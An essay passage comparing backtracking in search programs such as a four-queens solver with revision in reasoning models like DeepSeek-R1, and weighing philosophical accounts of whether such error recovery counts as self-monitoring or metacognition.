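# Backtracking search and the question of whether error recovery is self-monitoring

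## Retreat in search programs and revision in reasoning models

A backtracking program builds a solution to a problem one choice at a time. When its choices so far leave no way forward, it undoes a recent one and tries another. Search programs, constraint solvers and planners have worked like this since the 1960s, and hardly anyone has called them self-aware. Reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, also stop, reject a step and try again. Some writers count this as self-monitoring, which is a candidate for the most basic form of self-awareness. But the two behaviours look much the same from the outside, so we should judge them the same way unless reasoning models do something that the older programs do not.

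### Depth-first search on the four-queens puzzle

The simplest program of this kind uses depth-first search, which follows one line of choices as far as it can before considering another. The French engineer Charles Pierre Trémaux studied a version of it in the nineteenth century for getting through mazes, and the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer coined the word "backtrack" in the 1950s. The four-queens puzzle is small enough that the search can be followed by hand.

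The task is to put four queens on a four-by-four board so that no queen attacks another. Queens attack along rows, columns and diagonals. Since two queens can't share a row, the program puts one in each row and only has to choose the columns. That leaves 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 arrangements, of which the program will check very few.

The program starts by putting a queen in column 1 of row 1. In row 2 it tests the squares from left to right. The first queen attacks column 1 directly and column 2 diagonally, so the second queen goes in column 3. Now row 3 has no safe square, because the first queen covers column 1 and the second covers columns 2, 3 and 4. The program moves the second queen to column 4. This frees column 2 in row 3, and a third queen goes there, but then row 4 has no safe square. The program returns to row 3, where columns 3 and 4 also fail the test, then to row 2, where the queen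 is already in the last column, and finally to row 1. It moves the first queen to column 2. Each remaining row then has exactly one safe square, in column 4, then column 1, then column 3, and the puzzle is solved.

As a list of columns, the run looks like this:

```
1
1 3         row 3 has no safe square
1 4
1 4 2       row 4 has no safe square
2
2 4
2 4 1
2 4 1 3     solution
```

Each line is also all the program needs to store about its progress. Programmers call a list like this, where the program adds and removes choices only at the end, a stack. Because the program tries columns in a fixed order, it can work out from the last entry which columns in that row remain untried.

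The test is arithmetic. Two queens in different rows, one in row $r_1$, column $c_1$ and the other in row $r_2$, column $c_2$, attack each other if $c_1 = c_2$ (same column) or $|r_1 - r_2| = |c_1 - c_2|$ (same diagonal). The trigger for going back is that the program has tried every remaining column in the current row and none has passed the test.

Every placement in this run was legal when the program made it, and the test gave the right answer each time. The only trouble was that no solution begins with a queen in column 1 of row 1. A partial solution that the program reached by correct steps but cannot complete is a dead end. The four-queens program uses each failure only to choose the next column to try. Its more elaborate descendants, the conflict-driven solvers, also analyse each failure and record a new constraint from it, which gives them a better claim to monitor themselves.

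### Reasoning models and their revisions

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, one is picked, and the process repeats. An ordinary language model can write out some intermediate steps before answering. But *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) observes that it tends to follow a single approach, and that if the approach fails it "is unable to backtrack and explore alternatives". Reasoning models do explore alternatives. OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 how much this could achieve, but the company kept the model's reasoning text private. DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI in January 2025, was the first highly capable model whose reasoning anyone could read. It is now an old model, but it is useful here because its developers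 described how the revisions arose.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of a first version called R1-Zero, which wrote sixteen attempts at each training question. A rule-based check rewarded attempts whose final answer matched the known one, and gave a further reward for setting out the reasoning in the required format. Training then made attempts that scored above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Nobody graded the reasoning, and the company skipped the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked examples. As training went on, the attempts grew longer, and accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in passages where the model went back over its work. Revision and accuracy both increased during training, but this doesn't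 show that the revisions caused the gain in accuracy. The released model, R1, also trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, so its style comes partly from imitation.

DeepSeek-AI published one example of what it called an "aha moment", in which its model works on the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It returns to the original equation and begins as it did before, by squaring both sides. The algebra printed before the interruption is correct, so no visible error prompted it.

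From here on, "revision" means any point in a reasoning model's text where the model rejects or replaces something it wrote earlier. The following invented trace contains two revisions and is far shorter and tidier than a real one.

> I need two whole numbers with sum 31 and product 228. The product is even, so suppose both numbers are even. But then the sum would be even, and 31 is odd. That can't work. Alternatively, the numbers are the roots of x² − 31x + 228 = 0. The discriminant is 31² − 4 × 228 = 961 − 902 = 59. Wait, that is wrong: 4 × 228 is 912, so the discriminant is 49, and its square root is 7. The numbers are (31 + 7)/2 = 19 and (31 − 7)/2 = 12. Check: 19 × 12 = 228.

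When the model writes "alternatively", it drops an assumption that could not have led to a solution, much as the four-queens program gives up on column 1. It writes "wait" when replacing a product it had miscalculated. That is a mistake of its own rather than a dead end, and the four-queens run contains nothing equivalent.

The mechanisms also differ. The four-queens program takes the failed queen off the board and keeps only the place where the search resumes. A reasoning model only adds text, so the rejected 902 stays in the passage from which the model computes every later token. The model also has no stack to prevent it from repeating work, and in practice it does repeat work. Marjanović and colleagues found that R1's reasoning follows a regular order. It states the goal, breaks the problem down, reaches an interim answer, and then reconsiders in repeated cycles. Early cycles often try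 something new, but many of the others re-examine a formulation the model has already considered, which the researchers call rumination.

For each problem, R1's accuracy peaked within a range of reasoning lengths and was substantially lower beyond it. In a preliminary look at two later models, Qwen3 reasoned much like R1, but gpt-oss had a very different style. So the word "wait" in a trace is, on its own, weak evidence that the reasoning had gone wrong, or that the model had detected the error if there was one.

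### Self-monitoring, metacognition and minimal self-awareness

People use the term *self-monitoring* loosely in this debate. Here it means that a system tracks the state or quality of its own processing and uses the result to guide that processing. A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it tracks and acts on the temperature of a room rather than its own processing. Nor does a program that records its own faults in a log file but never uses that record.

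Psychologists use the term *metacognition* for monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. The child psychologist John Flavell coined it in the 1970s. Examples include sensing that a forgotten name will soon come back and deciding to reread a paragraph one didn't understand.

*Minimal self-awareness* is the least that a system must have to count as aware of itself in any sense. A system might have it without feeling or experiencing anything. Self-monitoring is a natural candidate for this minimum because it requires no body, autobiography, or concept of "I".

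The standard scheme for metacognition comes from the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, who around 1990 divided thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, and the meta level contains a model of the object level that tracks how the task is going. *Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) summarises monitoring as the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, and control as the flow from the meta level to the object level. For a student learning vocabulary, recalling the French for "hedge" belongs to the object level. Judging that the word has not stuck is monitoring, and deciding to study it for another five minutes is control.

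The four-queens program is easy to describe in terms of these two levels, with placing queens at the lower level and testing and retreating at the upper level. This description leaves open whether the test gives the program any information about its own processing or only about the board.

In 2017, the cognitive scientists Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* that the word "consciousness" conflates two kinds of computation. The first, C1, is global availability, in which the brain selects a piece of information and makes it available for memory, speech and action all at once. The second, C2, is self-monitoring, which they also call metacognition. They call all other processing unconscious, or C0, including sophisticated processing such as recognising faces.

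Dehaene and colleagues call error detection a "particularly clear example" of C2. People sometimes realise just after responding that they were wrong, and electrodes on the scalp pick up a characteristic signal at about that time, before any feedback has arrived. The researchers offer two possible explanations for how the same brain can make an error and then detect it. Evidence may go on accumulating after the decision and begin to favour a different response. Or two circuits may process the same data in parallel, one a low-level link from senses to movement and the other closer to the person's intention, and a mismatch between them signals the error.

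On this account, C2 can occur without C1. Typists, for example, slow down after hitting a wrong key even when they do not consciously notice the slip. C1 can also occur without C2, as when a person can recall and report a memory but has no accurate sense of how reliable it is. This matters for reasoning models because their revisions are all reports. A model could in principle write "wait, that is wrong" without monitoring itself, just as a system can monitor itself without reporting it.

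Their example of a machine with neither capacity is a car whose low-fuel light has come on. The light doesn't affect the rest of the car, which drives past petrol stations without stopping. With C1, the other parts of the car would receive the information and work on the problem together. C2 would take much more than reacting to a fault, because the car would have to keep a list of its own subprograms, estimate how likely each was to succeed at various tasks, and update the estimates when, for instance, a part failed. The three researchers thought that most machine-learning systems of 2017 had no self-monitoring, with exceptions such as a second neural network trained to predict how well the first would do.

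Olivia Carter and six co-authors replied that neither capacity is necessary or sufficient for subjective experience, and that if such processes were strong signs of consciousness, "we would have to admit that some machines are already conscious". Dehaene and colleagues answered that this begged the question, since experience might be only the right combination of the two capacities. Minimal self-awareness does not include experience, so the question about search programs and reasoning models does not depend on settling that dispute.

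### Who counts revision as metacognition

*AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a survey that treats awareness as a measurable capacity and sets consciousness aside. It describes o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as spontaneously recognising and correcting their own errors, "demonstrating another level of metacognition capability". Earlier methods prompted language models to criticise a first answer, and Li, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without outside feedback the models often failed to improve and could even get worse. Their claim about the newer models is stronger than their evidence, because they point to "aha moments", and the one that DeepSeek-AI printed shows no error before the model writes "wait".

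Li and colleagues distinguish metacognition from self-awareness. A table in their survey rates language-model dialogue systems "High" for metacognition but only "Low" for self-awareness, which they define as having a coherent identity and knowing one's body, actions and memories as one's own. Minimal self-awareness requires much less than that. The same table gives human infants a "No" for metacognition. Yet Dehaene and colleagues cite one-year-olds whose brains produce the error signal after a wrong choice, and slightly older infants who turn to a parent for help on just those trials where they are likely to fail. The two groups evidently use very different standards for metacognition.

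*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, offers a more cautious classification. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties in order to test AI systems against people. Metacognition includes error monitoring, "the ability to notice when errors are made", and error correction, the ability to adjust one's actions or strategies accordingly. The paper places planning among the executive functions and describes it as building up and pruning some kind of decision tree, which is a fair description of what the four-queens program does. Under this scheme, the abandoned assumption in the invented trace would be closer to planning, while the corrected product would fall under metacognition. The boundary is not firm, since the paper adds that some researchers class metacognitive control as an executive function too.

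Burnell and colleagues profile only hypothetical systems, not existing models. They say the scheme covers what a system can do and leaves open how it does it. A model that reliably caught its own errors would therefore earn the label whatever went on inside it. This makes sense for people who design tests, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the question is entirely about mechanism.

Some researchers reject the label for current models. Dong and colleagues grant that reasoning models backtrack and verify their own work, but argue that they lack a dedicated meta level in Nelson and Narens's sense. The symptoms they list are reasoning whose length does not fit the problem's difficulty, persistent miscalculations, and changes of strategy for no good reason. To address these, they add a second language model as the meta level. The system counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively"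 in each stretch of reasoning. When the count passes a threshold or too long has passed without a check, the second model inspects the stretch and inserts advice if it finds an error.

An outside checker and a cap on length together raised one mid-sized R1 descendant's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 84.0% to 85.7% and shortened its reasoning by about a third. These gains don't show that the original model had no monitoring of its own, because people with good metacognition also benefit from a second reader, and poor monitoring would produce the same symptoms as none.

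Li and colleagues, whose survey is otherwise generous with the term "metacognition", do not apply it to an autonomous vehicle with a subsystem that supervises its operating parameters and reports errors. They write that without agency or "a self-reflective mechanism", such monitoring "remains passive and reactive" and cannot alter the vehicle's primary processes on the basis of an internal evaluation. Their table lists "No" for metacognition in autonomous vehicles.

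This is reasonable enough for something like a warning lamp, but the four-queens program also changes what it does next when its test rules out every square in a row, and that test runs inside the program. If DeepSeek-R1 differs from the car because it can alter its main process, then a search program from the 1960s differs from the car in the same way. If the difference is agency or self-reflection, anyone who claims this has to explain what these are and why writing "wait" is evidence of them.

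## The argument that retreat from failure is not self-monitoring

The four-queens program retreats when a row has no safe square, and DeepSeek-R1 retreats when an assumption leads nowhere. Anyone who wants to call only the second of these self-monitoring has to answer the argument from search programs:

1. A search program detects that its current path has failed, goes back and tries another.
2. Detecting failure and retreating in this way is not self-monitoring.
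3. Revision in a reasoning model is the same kind of process.
4. Therefore, revision in a reasoning model is not self-monitoring.

The conclusion follows if "the same kind" means alike in every respect that matters for self-monitoring. It applies only to revisions, so a model might still monitor itself in some way that never appears in its text.

Hardly anyone denies the first premise. Even if the program detects nothing and merely runs out of columns, the argument gets stronger, because a program that detects nothing is an even worse candidate for self-monitoring. People who think some search programs monitor themselves reject the second premise. They can draw on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on whose account even a simple learning signal can represent another representation. Everyone else who resists the conclusion has to attack the third premise. Some think models retreat more flexibly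 than search programs. Others stress that models learned when to retreat through reward training, or that models catch their own mistakes as well as dead ends.

For the four-queens program, the second premise is easy to defend. The test compares the positions of two queens and would give the same result if a person had placed them by hand, so it is a test of the board. The trigger for going back is slightly more awkward, because it depends on which columns the program has already tried, and that is a fact about the program's own activity. Still, whether row 3 has a safe square is a fact about the board, however anyone finds it out, and a program that examined the whole row at once would retreat at the same point. This defence gets weaker as programs keep more records of how their search is going, so the second premise needs a more general justification to cover those programs as well.

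### Fly-swatting, the senses and Rey's machine

Philosophers had a similar dispute about animals. The philosopher Joëlle Proust holds that some animals monitor their own thinking even though they have no concept of a mind. Much of the evidence comes from opt-out tests. In one, the animal has to pick the longest of nine lines. A right answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a penalty, but the animal can decline the question for a smaller reward. Rhesus macaques and dolphins use this option to their advantage, while capuchin monkeys and pigeons don't.

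Someone might count declining as metacognition because one process in the animal represents the state of another, but Langland-Hassan objects in *Unwitting Self-Awareness?* that this would make metacognition far too common. When someone swats a fly, the brain predicts how the movement should go, compares the prediction with what is happening and corrects the arm. One process is checking and controlling another, so "suddenly fly-swatting and jump-roping become metacognitive events". Proust avoids the view he is attacking, and he adds in a footnote that the question is more delicate than he can address. But the example fits the second premise, because fly-swatting involves detecting and correcting an error, and few people would take it as evidence that someone is aware of their own mind.

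Keeping one's balance is another common example. Nagel (2014), in *The Meanings of Metacognition*, describes a subtler one, which she says would not count as metacognitive "in anyone's books". The nervous system combines sight, touch and hearing, giving each a weight that closely matches its current precision, so vision counts for less as darkness falls. Apparently, this doesn't require a separate mechanism to measure how unreliable vision has become and reduce its weight. When the visual signal gets noisier, a wider spread of neurons fires, and this in itself reduces vision's contribution to the combined estimate.

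According to Nagel, one requirement of Proust's own definition is missing, namely that one subsystem evaluates or represents another. The four-queens program comes closer to meeting this requirement than the senses do, because its test is a separate piece of code whose result goes to the part of the program that chooses columns. However, the test evaluates a placement on the board, not the part of the program that proposed it, so the second premise still holds.

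In 1983, the philosopher Georges Rey argued that existing machines could meet computational conditions that might seem sufficient for consciousness. Since hardly anyone believes that such machines are conscious, he took this as a reason to doubt that consciousness exists, even in people. *How to Eliminate Computational Eliminativism* (Pećnjak, 2005) lists eight conditions from a later paper by Rey. The machine needs rules of logic, a way of choosing between hypotheses, a way of making decisions, sensors and output devices. It also needs a "believer system" that lets it monitor, report and possibly modify its own states, and enough English to describe them. It must also insist that it is conscious, regardless of anyone's theory or instruments.

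Rey's argument is much like the argument from search programs, since in both a machine does the thing in question and nobody is impressed. But Rey treats self-monitoring as one of the conditions that a machine can meet, and denies that the machine is conscious. His argument therefore doesn't support the second premise, and someone who accepts his argument might well think that a program could monitor itself and that this wouldn't be very remarkable.

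Pećnjak makes two replies to Rey that also apply to search programs. The first uses a formula from physics:

$$F = k\,\frac{p_1 p_2}{r^2}$$

This expression gives the gravitational force between two bodies if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are masses, and the electrostatic force if they are electric charges. Similarly, "detect failure, go back, try again" may describe both the four-queens program and R1 without making them the same kind of process, so a shared description is not enough to support the third premise.

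His second reply is that Rey's argument can be run in reverse. We are certainly conscious, so if meeting the conditions is all there is to our minds, machines that meet them must be conscious too. Likewise, someone who is sure that R1's revisions are self-monitoring can keep the third premise and conclude that search programs monitor themselves. So it matters whether the second premise has better support than our reluctance to say that a puzzle solver monitors itself.

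### Proust's reply and what it leaves for machines

Proust answers the objection that her view counts too many things as metacognition. In the comments on her blog post *How does metacognition work?*, a reader suggests that squinting might be metacognitive, since it tracks how clearly one sees. Proust agrees, then considers whether the pupil reflex must count as well, since it also measures something and makes an adjustment. But the reflex's function is to protect the eye from too much light, whereas squinting is a way of trying to get information. Metacognition, she writes, "is defined by its specific function rather than by its control structure", and that function is to assess how well a cognitive activity such as perceiving, remembering or calculating is going, and to guide it accordingly. This rules out balance and fly-swatting, which serve to keep people upright and to hit flies.

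Proust's account also involves conscious feelings, such as the strong feeling someone may have of knowing a name they can't retrieve. She thinks the brain produces such feelings from how the search unfolds, without inspecting the contents of memory. In rats making a perceptual decision, for example, uncertainty shows up in how soon neural activity begins, how intense it is and how coherent it stays. She suggests the feelings are conscious because conscious feelings offer a low-effort way of deciding between options that compete for attention.

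It is unclear how much of this applies to a machine. The function that Proust describes excludes the fly-swatter but not, at first sight, the four-queens program, which exists to find an answer and retreats only for that purpose. In this respect the program is more like someone trying to remember a name than someone trying to stay upright. One could object that the purpose belongs to the programmer, but by the same reasoning R1's purposes might belong to DeepSeek-AI.

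Requiring conscious feelings would exclude the four-queens program, if it has none. It would also mean that we would have to decide whether a reasoning model is conscious before we could decide whether it monitors itself, and the concept of minimal self-awareness was meant to leave that question aside. Proust's own examples don't all require consciousness. She counts squinting as a sign of metacognitive monitoring whether or not the person notices it, and compares the unconscious control of thinking to the way expert typists correct errors without being aware of them. She describes the question of why such feelings are conscious at all as difficult and still open.

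She also relies on a condition from the psychologist Robert Hampton, which is easier to apply to machines. The information that controls the behaviour must not already be present in the stimulus. A person can learn to press a light switch whenever it is dark without ever assessing how likely they are to misperceive something, because the darkness is enough to prompt them. The four-queens program fails Hampton's condition because everything that makes it retreat is on the board.

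It is less clear whether a reasoning model passes. In the invented trace about the two numbers, the wrong product was in the text, and a model might find it the way it would find an error in a stranger's homework. The closest counterpart to the rats' cues would be a signal in the model's internal computation that differs when the model is likely to go wrong and affects what it does next. We can't tell from the word "wait" whether there is such a signal. On this reading, Proust's reply supports the second premise for simple search programs and leaves the third undecided.

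### Carruthers's two concepts

The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers a more principled reason for the second premise. In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, he complains that psychologists who study animals use "metacognition" for two different things. In one sense, a process is metacognitive if it controls lower-level processes, as executive processes do when they direct attention, settle conflicts or search memory. In the other sense, a process is metacognitive if it involves a metarepresentation, which is a representation of another representation. The belief that one believes it is raining is a metarepresentation, because it is about a belief rather than the weather.

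Memory tests show how an animal can respond to a failed search without monitoring itself. Suppose a monkey sees an image and later has to choose whether to take a test on it. To choose well, it needs to take the test if an image comes to mind and decline otherwise. Carruthers argues that the monkey can do this without thinking about its own memory. It can search its memory with a question such as "What was on the screen?", and the answer, if one comes, is about the screen. A person might describe the same kind of search by saying, "I was trying to remember what had been on the screen," but the search probably isn't metarepresentational even though the description is.

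He explains declining when uncertain in a similar way. The animal rehearses pressing a key and, based on its background knowledge, the action seems unlikely to succeed and so becomes unattractive. The animal doesn't have to represent itself as uncertain. He predicts that people with impaired metarepresentation should still opt out sensibly, but that their verbal judgements of their own uncertainty will match their performance less well. At the time of writing, he knew of no one who had tested this.

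The four-queens program has a good deal of control in Carruthers's first sense, because it determines what to try, when to stop and where to resume. But the list "1 4 2" represents three queens on a board, and nothing in the program represents the list as a guess, or as something the program once accepted and now rejects. If self-monitoring requires metarepresentation, the second premise is true of this program, and plausibly of most programs like it.

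It is a substantial assumption that self-monitoring requires metarepresentation. Carruthers describes executive processes as "monitoring and controlling" other processes without metarepresenting them, and the definition of self-monitoring used so far doesn't mention metarepresentation either. So his distinction gives a clear reason to deny that search programs think about their own thinking, but denying that they monitor themselves takes a further argument. One could add metarepresentation to the definition, but that would exclude the monkeys in the opt-out tests, and perhaps the one-year-olds whose brains react to their own wrong choices.

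Raising the standard also makes the third premise harder to defend. When a reasoning model writes "that is wrong" about a product it calculated two sentences earlier, its sentence at least has the form of a metarepresentation, since one statement is about the truth of another. Langland-Hassan describes a further step, in which a person moves from judging that a question is very difficult to believing something about themselves, that they don't know the answer. The four-queens program has no equivalent of this step. On a three-by-three board it would report that there is no solution, which is a claim about the puzzle. A reasoning model can write "I don't know how to solve this", which at least has the form of a claim about itself.

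A defender of the argument can borrow Carruthers's reply that people give metarepresentational reports of processes that aren't metarepresentational. The form of a sentence therefore doesn't show what kind of process produced it. Language models are also trained on an enormous number of sentences in which people describe their own thinking. To defend the third premise, the defender should try to show that a process with no more self-monitoring than the four-queens program could produce the same kind of text.

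### Language models trained on the traces of search programs

Researchers have built models that come close to showing this. One of the earlier examples is *Stream of Search*, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues published in 2024. They trained a language model on written records of search algorithms at work. The method has four steps:

1. An ordinary search program works on a puzzle.
2. The researchers turn its whole run into text, including the paths that failed and the points where it went back.
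3. A language model trains on many such texts by learning to predict each next token.
4. Given a new puzzle, the model writes out a search of its own, with its own failed paths and returns, and ends with an answer if it finds one.

If the model were trained on the earlier four-queens run, it would learn that "row 4 has no safe square" tends to come after a list like "1 4 2", and that a shorter list tends to come next. Its output would read like an account of someone noticing a failure and reconsidering. But in the run itself, a test on column numbers detected the failure. If that test involved no self-monitoring, it's hard to see how predicting a transcript of it would add any.

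Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, went further and built the retreat into the system around the model. They used a puzzle called Countdown, in which the player reaches a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers, using each once. To make 62 from 2, 39, 45 and 10, one can take 45 − 39 = 6, then 10 × 6 = 60, then 60 + 2 = 62. They used two small versions of Meta's language model Llama 3.2, one with about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and the other with about three billion.

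Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. Each of the others contained the start of a correct solution, then one bad step, then a special marker meaning "go back". Of the bad steps, 20% were exploration errors, taken from a depth-first search that had strayed from the solution, 40% were false equations, and 40% used a number that wasn't available.

The researchers wanted the model to recognise bad steps without learning to make them. For the examples with bad steps, they therefore trained it to minimise

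$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(y_j \mid x_j) + \log p(B \mid x_j, y_j, e_j)\Big]$$

where $x_j$ is the puzzle, $y_j$ the correct first part, $e_j$ the bad step and $B$ the marker. The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the correct beginning. The second rewards it for giving a high probability to the marker once a bad step has appeared. No term rewards it for predicting the bad step itself.

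When the trained model works on a new puzzle, a conventional program runs the search. It samples several continuations from the model and puts those without a marker into a pool of candidates. For some of those with a marker, it deletes the last step and has the model continue from there. Finally, it picks the candidate to which the model assigns the highest probability. So the program does the backtracking, and the model generates the next steps and the markers that trigger backtracking.

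The table shows the share of puzzles solved. The first four rows are for the one-billion-parameter Llama. "Seen targets" are target numbers that appeared in training, but with different numbers to combine.

| Method | Seen targets | New targets |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on correct solutions only, one attempt | 28.6% | 28.9% |
| Bad steps and markers added, one attempt | 28.9% | 27.1% |
| The same, 32 continuations, no going back | 70.7% | 72.1% |
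| The same, 32 continuations, one round of going back | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| Depth-first search, at most 32 retreats | 49.1% | 48.9% |
| Depth-first search, at most 64 retreats | 60.0% | 61.1% |
| *Stream of Search* | 57.5% | 53.4% |

The comparison with depth-first search depends on the cap. Four numbers allow few enough combinations to try them all, which is how the researchers found the correct solutions. In the published version of the paper, Yang and colleagues report 68.8% and 66.6% for the larger model at its best, so size didn't help.

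Backtracking added only two or three percentage points. Most of the gain remained when the program sampled 32 continuations without backtracking. Sampling alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, since beam search, a standard method that also keeps several continuations at once, scored only 36.1% on seen targets with the same trained model. Yang and colleagues conclude that the marker works as an implicit judgement of the current state. They then trained the model on the correct solutions the system had found. After three rounds, this produced the most accurate version, which solved 79.6% of the puzzles in a single pass without backtracking. It averaged 34 tokens, compared with 3,160 for *Stream of Search*.

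This is about as good a case for the third premise as any. The system has the same loop as the four-queens program, but a language model replaces the fixed order of columns and the exact test. If the model is judging whether 2, 10 and 6 can still make 62, its judgement is about the puzzle, even though a learned judgement may sound more like self-monitoring than an exact test does. A chess program judges positions in much the same way.

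Two things weaken the case, however. First, four-fifths of the bad steps in training were false equations or broken rules, which a correctly written search program never has to look for in its own work. The researchers planted those errors, but the model has to catch its own when it solves a new puzzle. Second, DeepSeek-AI didn't describe training R1 on the traces of search programs. The Countdown models show only that a search process can produce text full of retreats, so they support the third premise only if one assumes that R1's revisions come from something similar.

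### Whether the text records a process at all

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, reject the idea that a reasoning model's intermediate text shows its thinking. They accept that models often do better when they write such text first. But since training usually rewards only the final answer, they see no reason to expect the text to be a correct or even meaningful record. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) makes a similar claim based on experiments. It argues that intermediate text helps performance without having a meaning that users can rely on, and that developers who only want better performance needn't force it to have one.

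Kambhampati and colleagues apply this to the "aha moment" in the DeepSeek paper. A person who says "aha" may be reporting a sudden change of mind. They argue that a language model has no internal state that could have changed in this way, and that the only difference after it writes "aha" is one more token in its input.

This is a good reason not to picture a mind that has been struggling in silence and suddenly understands, but it doesn't rule out self-monitoring. Something in the model's computation made "wait" more probable at that point than the next line of algebra, and this might have been a check on the earlier lines. A check doesn't need a lasting internal state. The four-queens test works without keeping any memory from one call to the next. Kambhampati and colleagues also limit their claim to what users can infer from the text, and exempt research into how the text helps the model.

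The position of Kambhampati and colleagues only partly supports the argument from search programs. They agree that writing "wait" is no evidence of self-monitoring, but they also think it is a mistake to believe that a model trained on an algorithm's traces has learned the algorithm. One example is Searchformer, which was trained on traces of the search algorithm A*. Its developers described it as searching more efficiently than A* because its traces were shorter. If Kambhampati and colleagues are right, a trace that looks like search may not come from search, which puts in doubt both the third premise and the claims of those who see metacognition in the text.

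Yang and colleagues have their own doubts about models that only imitate traces, reporting that such a model, unable to delete its failed steps, often falls into loops or loses track of which numbers it has left. A defender of the argument can answer that a faulty copy of a search program is no closer to self-monitoring than the original. That seems right, but it rests on a slightly different premise, that revision has nothing relevant to self-monitoring that search lacks. This premise is weaker because it allows large differences between revision and search, but it is all the argument needs.

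### Newell and Simon's objection

The argument may prove too much, because it seems to apply to people as well. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, spent years describing human problem solving as search. They asked people to think aloud while solving puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. They charted each person's steps from the recordings, including the points where the person dropped an assumption and went back to an earlier position. *Human Problem Solving*, their 1972 book, describes this as movement through a space of possible states. They also wrote programs that searched such spaces.

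Suppose we replace the model's revisions in the third premise with a person's retreats. If retreat in a search program isn't self-monitoring, and a person who gives up an assumption is doing the same kind of thing, then the person isn't self-monitoring either. But people plainly do monitor themselves, so something must be wrong with the argument.

The best reply is to accept the conclusion about the retreat and deny that it matters much. Someone solving the letter puzzle who finds that two letters need the same digit and goes back may do no more self-monitoring than the four-queens program does. Carruthers thinks something similar about searching one's memory. We credit people with self-monitoring on other evidence, such as the way typists slow down after a slip they haven't noticed.

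The other evidence varies in quality. The psychologist Nate Kornell, whom Nagel discusses, points out that people may judge how certain they are from cues also available to an onlooker, such as how long they took to answer or whether they wavered. An experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, which Nagel also describes, is harder to explain away. They asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Most people can recall six fairly easily but find twelve difficult. Those asked for twelve came up with more evidence of their assertiveness, yet they rated themselves as less assertive. Apparently they took the difficulty of remembering as a sign that there wasn't much to remember.

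In another version, participants listened to music while they tried to remember. The effect disappeared if the researchers had told them that the music made recall harder. They still found the task difficult, but they no longer treated the difficulty as information about themselves. The pattern depended on how difficult they found recall and what they thought caused the difficulty. What they recalled can't explain it, because twelve examples should have made them seem more assertive.

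This reply saves the argument from absurdity, but only by limiting what the argument can show about reasoning models. If people can monitor themselves even though their retreats don't show it, the same may be true of R1. A closer parallel to Schwarz's experiment would make a model's processing harder without changing the problem or the text, and test whether its revisions change.

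## The view that some search programs monitor themselves

Some search programs respond both to the state of the problem and to how well their own search is going. Glucose, a solver for logic problems, abandons its current line of search when its recently learned constraints are of lower quality than usual, even if that line has not failed. If a person gave up on an approach because it had stopped producing anything useful, we would say they were keeping track of their own progress. Anyone willing to say the same of Glucose has a reason to reject the second premise of the argument from search programs, which holds that detecting failure and retreating is not self-monitoring. On this view, we are reluctant to credit search programs with self-monitoring out of habit. We formed that habit on simple programs like the four-queens search and did not reconsider it when programmers began to write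 solvers that record their own reasoning.

### From blind retreat to recorded reasons

In the early 1970s, many AI programs got their backtracking from the programming language. When a line of reasoning failed, Carl Hewitt's language Planner and its simplified version, Micro-Planner, automatically undid the most recent choice and tried the next option. Sussman and McDermott complained in *Why Conniving is Better than Planning* (1972) that this encouraged inefficient programs and hid from users what was happening. Jon Doyle, then a graduate student at MIT, observed in *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning* (1976) that Micro-Planner made automatic backtracking almost unavoidable, and that the technique then fell out of favour. In programs of this style, one branch of the search had essentially no influence on another.

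Suppose, for example, that a program has to arrange a meeting. It chooses Tuesday, assumes that Anna will attend, picks a length, picks a room, and only then finds that Anna is away on Tuesdays. If it always undoes its most recent choice, it will try every other room before it tries another length. With ten rooms and four lengths, it fails forty times for the same reason before it changes the day or drops the assumption that Anna will attend.

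Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman found a way round this in a program for analysing electronic circuits, described in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (1976). The program attached a justification to every fact it deduced, naming the earlier facts and the rule it had used. When a set of assumptions led to a contradiction, it used the justifications to find the assumptions responsible, a method Stallman and Sussman called dependency-directed backtracking. In the meeting example, the justifications lead back to Tuesday and to Anna's attendance, so the program leaves the room and the length unchanged. It also records that this pair of assumptions can't hold together, so it never again tries a combination that contains both.

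Doyle turned the idea into a general component, the truth maintenance system, which keeps a problem solver's beliefs consistent. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, Doyle (1978) calls each belief a node and gives it a list of justifications. A node is "in" if at least one of its justifications currently holds, and "out" otherwise. A statement and its negation can both be out when the program has no reason to accept either, so "out" doesn't mean false. An assumption is a node that is in partly because some other node is out. For example, "the meeting is on Tuesday" can be in as long as "the meeting is not on Tuesday" is out.

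When the program derives a contradiction, the system does the following:

1. It traces the contradiction back through the justifications and collects the assumptions underneath, here Tuesday and Anna's attendance.
2. It creates a new node, called a nogood, which states that these assumptions cannot all be true.
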